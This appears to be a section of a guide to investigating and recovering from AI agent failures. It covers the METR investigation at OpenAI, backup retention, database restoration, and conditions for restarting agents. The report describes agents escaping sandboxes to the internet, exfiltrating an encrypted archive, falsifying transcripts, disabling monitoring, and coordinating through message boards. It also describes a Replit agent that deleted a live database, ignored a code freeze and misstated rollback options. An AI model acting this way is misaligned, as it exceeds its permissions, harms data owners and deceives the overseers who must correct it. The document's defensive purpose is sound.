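So the AI saves time on average only if p, the probability that its diagnosis is right, is above 75%. An AI that is right 80% of the time saves an average of four minutes per incident, and one that is right 70% of the time loses four. Accuracy is likely to be lower for concealed failures, because the AI will often be reading the same false records that caused the delay. The average also doesn't show the worst case, in which a wrong diagnosis leads someone to overwrite a good backup.

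The shop can keep most of the speed and avoid much of the risk by paging the engineer when the AI starts work. The AI gets read-only access that excludes stored secrets, and it runs on a different model from the agents it may be investigating. It presents a timeline based on the top two ranks of evidence, along with two or three explanations and a check that would distinguish them, rather than a single diagnosis. The engineer is involved from the start and has less reason to settle on the AI's first guess.

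### Who investigates, and on whose terms

An organisation that investigates its own agent has reasons to prefer a reassuring answer. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, METR proposed that AI companies log all incidents of this kind and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review those investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents, and a full investigation could take weeks or months, so companies would have to choose carefully which ones to investigate fully. METR suggested that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

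Its work at OpenAI was one of those narrower investigations.

| What METR proposed in July | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main research model |
| Read the complete transcripts | About 1,300, all but one from 7 July or later |
| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
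| Search training data for the origins of the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ask whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Outside the agreed scope |
| Judge whether the planned repairs address the cause | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message board in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. In return, METR could describe these terms and state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR wrote that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

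Critics argue that an investigation on these terms isn't independent. The company chose the period and limited the questions, could redact the answers, and will decide whether to invite the same people back. Some also object that the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when the first message board still existed, and so could not establish how the agents had come to cooperate.

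METR had conceded part of this in its report. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it didn't want to discourage others from inviting investigators in. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its claims. This is unusually candid, though readers can't tell which passages the concerns changed. METR also disclosed that it had agreed not to investigate the origins of the behaviour.

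The critics are right about the investigation's terms, but it was more than a formality. When message tracing showed that most of the evidence was missing, METR said so in its draft, and OpenAI supplied a far more complete set. Being able to measure completeness gave the investigators some leverage that their contract did not. They then discovered the falsified transcripts, a finding unfavorable to OpenAI.

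Anthropic has since signed a broader agreement with METR to investigate its own incidents. It lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend, and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. It also covers transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, so METR should be able to look for earlier signs of the same behaviour, which it could not do at OpenAI. But access still depends on the company's consent, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

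Until a law requires such access, organisations can settle the most important terms before an incident. The investigator should choose which records to examine and be able to ask for more if a test shows that some are missing. The organisation may remove secrets from the report, such as working credentials or details of an unfixed flaw, but not conclusions. If the organisation refuses a request, the investigator should be free to publish the request and the reason given for refusing it.

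## Restoring data and returning agents to work

An investigation into an agent's failure can take weeks, but an organisation usually needs its data back sooner. Staff would normally restore last night's backup, but after a concealed failure that backup contains the damage too.

### How long to keep backups

Suppose the shop backs up its customer database every night. Its coding agent starts damaging records on day 0, and someone notices on day 21. If the shop keeps each copy for 14 days, its oldest copy is from day 7, so it has no clean copy. If it keeps copies for 35 days, it still has 14 from before the damage. But the newest of those is about three weeks old, so restoring it will lose three weeks of genuine orders and corrections unless staff can replay them, even if the shop's recovery point objective is one day.

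Backup copies also keep expiring while people investigate. With 28-day retention, the shop would have seven clean copies on day 21 and would lose the last one six days later. As with logs, the plan should name someone who can suspend routine deletion. Retention should cover the longest time a failure could stay hidden, plus one backup interval and the time needed to find out when the damage began.

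Common defaults are shorter than that. CISA advises organisations to make sure they can roll data back at least seven days. Replit keeps seven days of history for its customers' live databases by default, and at most 28 days on its more expensive plans. Seven days is easier to defend for ransomware, malicious software that encrypts data so that criminals can demand payment. Its victims know about the damage immediately (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026, *Ransomware Risk Management*), whereas nobody gets an immediate warning when an agent stores a wrong address.

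Keeping every nightly copy for a year would be expensive. The November 2024 guidance *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a cheaper example in which daily copies are kept for a month and monthly copies for a year, or about 42 copies instead of 365. However, restore points more than a month old would then be a month apart. If a failure stayed hidden for 83 days, as the Medicare break-in did, the newest clean copy could be a month older than the damage, and staff would have nearly four months of changes to replay.

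NCSC also recommends keeping backups for a fixed time rather than a fixed number of them, so that an attacker can't push out the good copies by making many bad ones. A careful agent could push out the good copies by accident. If the shop keeps its latest 14 backups and the agent makes one before each of 20 batches of work in a night, that night's backups replace all the earlier ones.

### Keeping backups out of an agent's reach

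Keeping backups for a long time doesn't help if an agent can delete them. At PocketOS, one deletion removed the live data and made the backups look lost too. CISA recommends the 3-2-1 rule: three copies of important files on two types of storage, with one copy off site. This protects well against fires and failed disks, but not against an agent with an administrator account that can delete all three copies. A better test is whether any credential in the agent's inventory entry gives control over both the data and the backups.

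NCSC wrote its guidance with attackers in mind, but most of its safeguards work whatever the motive.

| What an agent could do | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Delete or overwrite the copies | Immutable copies, which nobody can change or delete before a date set in advance |
| Request deletion using an administrator's credentials | The backup service refuses, and a person must confirm any exception through a separate channel |
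| Shorten the retention period or stop the backups | A second person's approval, and an alert that doesn't pass through the shop's own systems |
| Delete the key that decrypts the copies | A spare key on paper in a safe |
| Delete the accounts that staff use to reach the backups | A way in that the shop has agreed with the provider beforehand, such as a passphrase given by phone |

The backup account needs its own credentials, stored where no agent can read them. The UK's Department for Education gives schools this advice about cloud backups, and adds that only specifically authorised devices should be able to modify those backups. It also helps if the backup service connects to the database and copies the data itself, using a read-only account. An agent that takes over the database's machine then won't find a password for the backup store there.

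A deletion delay is weaker protection than an immutable copy because somebody has to notice the deletion in time. Microsoft's Azure Backup keeps deleted backups for 14 days and can require extra authorisation to turn this off. If the shop's agent deleted the backups on day 0 and nobody looked until day 21, the delay would have expired a week earlier. NCSC warns about this and wants alerts for mass deletions and for backups that stop. However, immutable copies preserve personal data that customers may later ask the shop to erase, which is one reason to set an end date for them.

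### Restoring the database step by step

Suppose that on day 0 the shop's coding agent rewrites a nightly program that updates customers' addresses. The new version changes about 80 addresses a night and gets 10 of them wrong. The shop learns of the problem from complaints on day 21 and halts the agent and the program.

Staff first look for the earliest suspect change, which may be much older than the first complaint. If they tested the backups one by one, they could easily mistake the first damaged copy for a clean one. It contains only 10 wrong addresses out of 20,000, so a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them just 14% of the time. The database's log is a better guide because it should show when the new program first ran. Staff then choose the last copy made before that moment and compare some of its addresses with the delivery company's records, since a check for damaged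 files wouldn't reveal a wrong address.

The shop then has to choose between repairing the live database, which keeps every change that staff don't know to be bad, and doing a full restore, which keeps only the changes they know to be good. A repair is quicker and loses nothing if the log lists every change the program made and nobody has acted on the wrong addresses. A full restore is safer if the log has gaps or the agent had wider access than expected.

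Before a full restore, staff should save a copy of the damaged database, because it also holds three weeks of genuine work. Replit warns customers that after they restore a live database to an earlier point, they can go further back but not forward again.

The shop should restore the old copy onto a machine with no outside connections and all scheduled jobs switched off, because the copy may bring back passwords the shop has since cancelled and jobs that would resend three-week-old emails.

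Next they sort the changes made since the clean copy by origin. At 600 changes a day, there would be 12,600.

| Who or what made the change | Number | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, through the website | 8,400 | Replay them, including requests to erase data |
| Employees | 2,100 | Replay them, after checking any that relied on a wrong address |
| The agent's program | 1,680 | Leave them out and redo the work from the customers' original requests |
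| Other programs | 420 | Run those programs again on the corrected data |

To separate the agent's changes from people's, staff need logs that show whether the agent or the account's owner made each change. They should hold back any change whose origin they can't establish until somebody has checked it.

Most of the 10,500 changes by customers and employees can be reapplied automatically. But suppose 3% cause conflicts, for example because a customer corrected an address that the program had just corrupted. Resolving those 315 conflicts at two minutes each would take more than ten hours, far beyond the shop's two-hour recovery time objective. The plan should therefore set a separate, longer objective for failures discovered late. The shop could reopen sooner by taking new orders in a separate database and merging them later.

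Finally, staff compare the rebuilt database with outside records, such as the payment company's list of orders. They can reopen the database for reading first, then for changes by employees, and last for changes by customers, keeping the agent off throughout.

### What a restore cannot undo

A restored database may be missing records of things that happened after the backup was made. Suppose a shop restores a three-week-old backup and had refunded 40 customers since then. The restored database would show those refunds as still due, and a program that pays outstanding refunds would pay them again. Staff should load the payment company's records into the database before switching any such program back on.

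Other effects are outside the shop's systems altogether, so the shop has to compensate for them.

| What happened | What the shop can do |
|---|---|
| The agent emailed customers false information | Send a correction to everyone on the mail server's list of recipients, which may be longer than the agent's |
| It paid the wrong person | Ask the payment company to reverse the payment, or ask the recipient to return it |
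| It sent parcels to strangers | Send replacements, arrange collection, and tell customers whose names and orders a stranger has seen |
| It exposed a password | Replace the password and look for any use of the old one |
| It exposed home addresses | Warn the customers, since they can't replace an address as they would a password |

A leak is the hardest kind of damage to undo. OpenAI reports that an agent copied a private 16 MB archive of test material from Hugging Face, encrypted it, and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. Deleting the dataset stops new downloads but does not remove any copies people have already made. The encryption may have kept outsiders from reading the archive, but its owners would still have to decide whether they could keep using it as a secret test.

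A short delay can make some of these actions reversible. If the shop holds an agent's bulk emails for an hour and its refunds until the next morning, staff can cancel them before they go out. The delay should be longer than the gap between independent checks, or emails and refunds may go out before anyone has reviewed them.

### Code and settings the agent wrote

Restoring the database does not remove the program that damaged it, and may also leave dangerous settings in place. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI created public load balancers, which pass internet traffic to a company's machines, and may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems. Restoring data from a backup would not have removed the load balancers. Staff should also compare current network rules, accounts, scheduled jobs and alert settings with a record from before day 0.

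Code needs a similar comparison, but an agent may have written too much for anyone to read quickly. Suppose the shop's agent has written 30,000 lines since the last version a person reviewed. At 300 lines an hour, reading all of them would take 100 hours. If 3,000 of those lines can delete data, move money, grant access or run backups, an engineer can read those in about ten hours. The shop can then run the rest with permissions so narrow that a fault does little harm, and review it over the following weeks.

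Rebuilding from the last reviewed version is sometimes quicker than reviewing the agent's code. SaaStr warns that human developers often find code written by AI agents hard to understand and extend. The team should also write some new tests, because if the agent misunderstood the task, its own tests may contain the same mistake and pass wrong code.

The restored code and data have to match. If the agent added a column to the customer table on day 5 and the database is restored to an earlier day, the current program will look for a column that no longer exists. Replit restores the live database and the code separately, so a customer has to restore both. Rolling back a development project on Replit also returns the agent's memory to an earlier state. This can remove a false account of the incident, but it can also remove the user's later instructions and warnings, which the user should save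 beforehand and enter again.

### Conditions for letting an agent back

Some agents shouldn't return to work. Once the shop has worked out how to convert an address correctly, an ordinary program may do the job more cheaply and predictably. If the shop still needs an agent, five conditions for its return are reasonable.

Before an agent returns to work, investigators should have found the cause of the failure, or at least shown which tasks, tools and data the failure needed, so that the agent can work without them. If a shop knows that its agent goes wrong only when it changes customer records, but not why, the agent can go back to editing the website.

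The agent should return to work with fewer permissions than before. For example, it might propose changes to addresses, which a separate program would apply after a check.

Staff should recreate the conditions of the failure and test the agent again. If the failure occurred in 2% of runs, they need about 150 clean runs to have much confidence in the repair, and 20 would give them very little. They should also count completed jobs, because an agent could pass a test for misreported deletions by refusing all work.

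After the agent returns to work, the shop should check it more closely for a set period. The agent's program damaged addresses for 21 days before anyone noticed, so two weeks without a detected problem under the same checks would be weak evidence that the agent is working properly. The shop needs a check that would have caught the original damage on the first night. The shop should also measure the period in jobs as well as days, because days when the agent is idle don't test it.

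A named person outside the team that uses the agent should approve its return, and the approval should list the model version, instructions, tools and permissions covered. If any of these change, the agent needs testing again. When a vendor runs the agent, the customer may not know about a change. SaaStr reports that Replit moved one of the models behind its agent to a new version without Lemkin knowing. He thought the agent's work had improved, but an unannounced change could also undo a repair. A customer should ask the vendor to keep the version fixed or give notice of changes.

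OpenAI and Replit each met some of these conditions.

| Condition | OpenAI's restart on 7 July | OpenAI after 20 July | Replit after July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause found or bounded | Found the software flaw but not the agents' wider behaviour | Traced the behaviour to impossible tasks and to rewards in training, among other causes | Identified the shared database |
| Permissions reduced | Removed the shared credential; kept the connection to the package server | Removed the package server from the research sandboxes; at first denied all outbound access | Barred the agent from changing live databases |
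| Failure tested again | No test reported | Built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task | Not among the announced changes |
| Closer checks | None reported for these evaluations | Expanded monitoring of reasoning and tool use | Not among the announced changes |
| Named approver | None reported | Planned to define who approves restoration | Not among the announced changes |

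After 20 July, OpenAI decided separately for each type of work whether a model could return. It says each return is subject to limits on the model's environment, network access and prompts, and to monitoring and review. ExploitGym stayed off, and lower-risk cyber evaluations weren't automatically cleared. This is much better than restarting everything at once, because an early failure affects only one type of work. But OpenAI hasn't published the results it requires before a type of work can restart, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the reviews are.

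### Did the repairs hold?

OpenAI's first repair failed within two days, when agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. The later repairs are harder to judge. Removing the server from the sandboxes closed that route completely, regardless of what the agents tried. But a model in training reached the internet by another route in September, and coding agents disabled monitoring in October. Although neither event shows that the July repairs failed, both show that closing one route is weak evidence about an agent's behaviour elsewhere, so checks need to continue even when the cause is bounded.

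Replit's main repair took much longer to reach everyone than planned. Within days of the July 2025 deletion, its chief executive said the company had begun separating development databases from live ones. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit expected the change to reach all users and applications within a few weeks. But Replit's documentation describes an older arrangement in which a copied app, the original and their published versions all shared one database. Replit did not shut those databases down until 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the deletion.

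The separation is also narrower than Replit first claimed. A spokesperson told The Cyber Express that the agent "cannot modify production data under any circumstance". The agent can now read a live database only through a read-only copy, which is a strong safeguard. But when a user publishes an app, changes the agent made to the structure of the development database also reach the live one. If the agent removed a column, publishing can delete that column's live data. Replit flags such changes, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval, so the protection depends on the user reading the warning. The spokesperson also said customers must control access to any outside systems they connect.

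Replit's other changes address the agent's false claim about rollback and its violation of the code freeze. The agent now has access to Replit's documentation, so it should be less likely to misstate the recovery options. A new planning mode lets users discuss ideas without the agent changing anything, but SaaStr doubts that this enforces a freeze.

Unverified posts on Replit's user forum suggest that problems continued. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user says the agent connected an app to the wrong live database and that finding the right one took eight hours. This happened even though the user had documented which database was which, so access to correct documentation may not prevent misreports. In *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, a user says an agent deleted a customer's data twice, and worries that the recovery period will run out before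 support replies. Another user asks whether the app was also using its development database for live data, which would have bypassed the main safeguard. Some users want to bypass that safeguard. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one asks how to go back to the old arrangement, and others explain how to connect a live app to the development database.

Lemkin went back to Replit after losing a database. SaaStr says he built more than ten live apps there, which people have used over 750,000 times. That is meaningful evidence that he trusts the platform, but it doesn't show how often the agent failed while he was building them. Forum posts overrepresent failures because people rarely post about an uneventful day, so neither source can give a failure rate.

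A customer can at least check whether the separation works in their own app. Replit's documentation suggests asking the agent or comparing the connection settings by hand. After an incident, the customer should compare the settings by hand.
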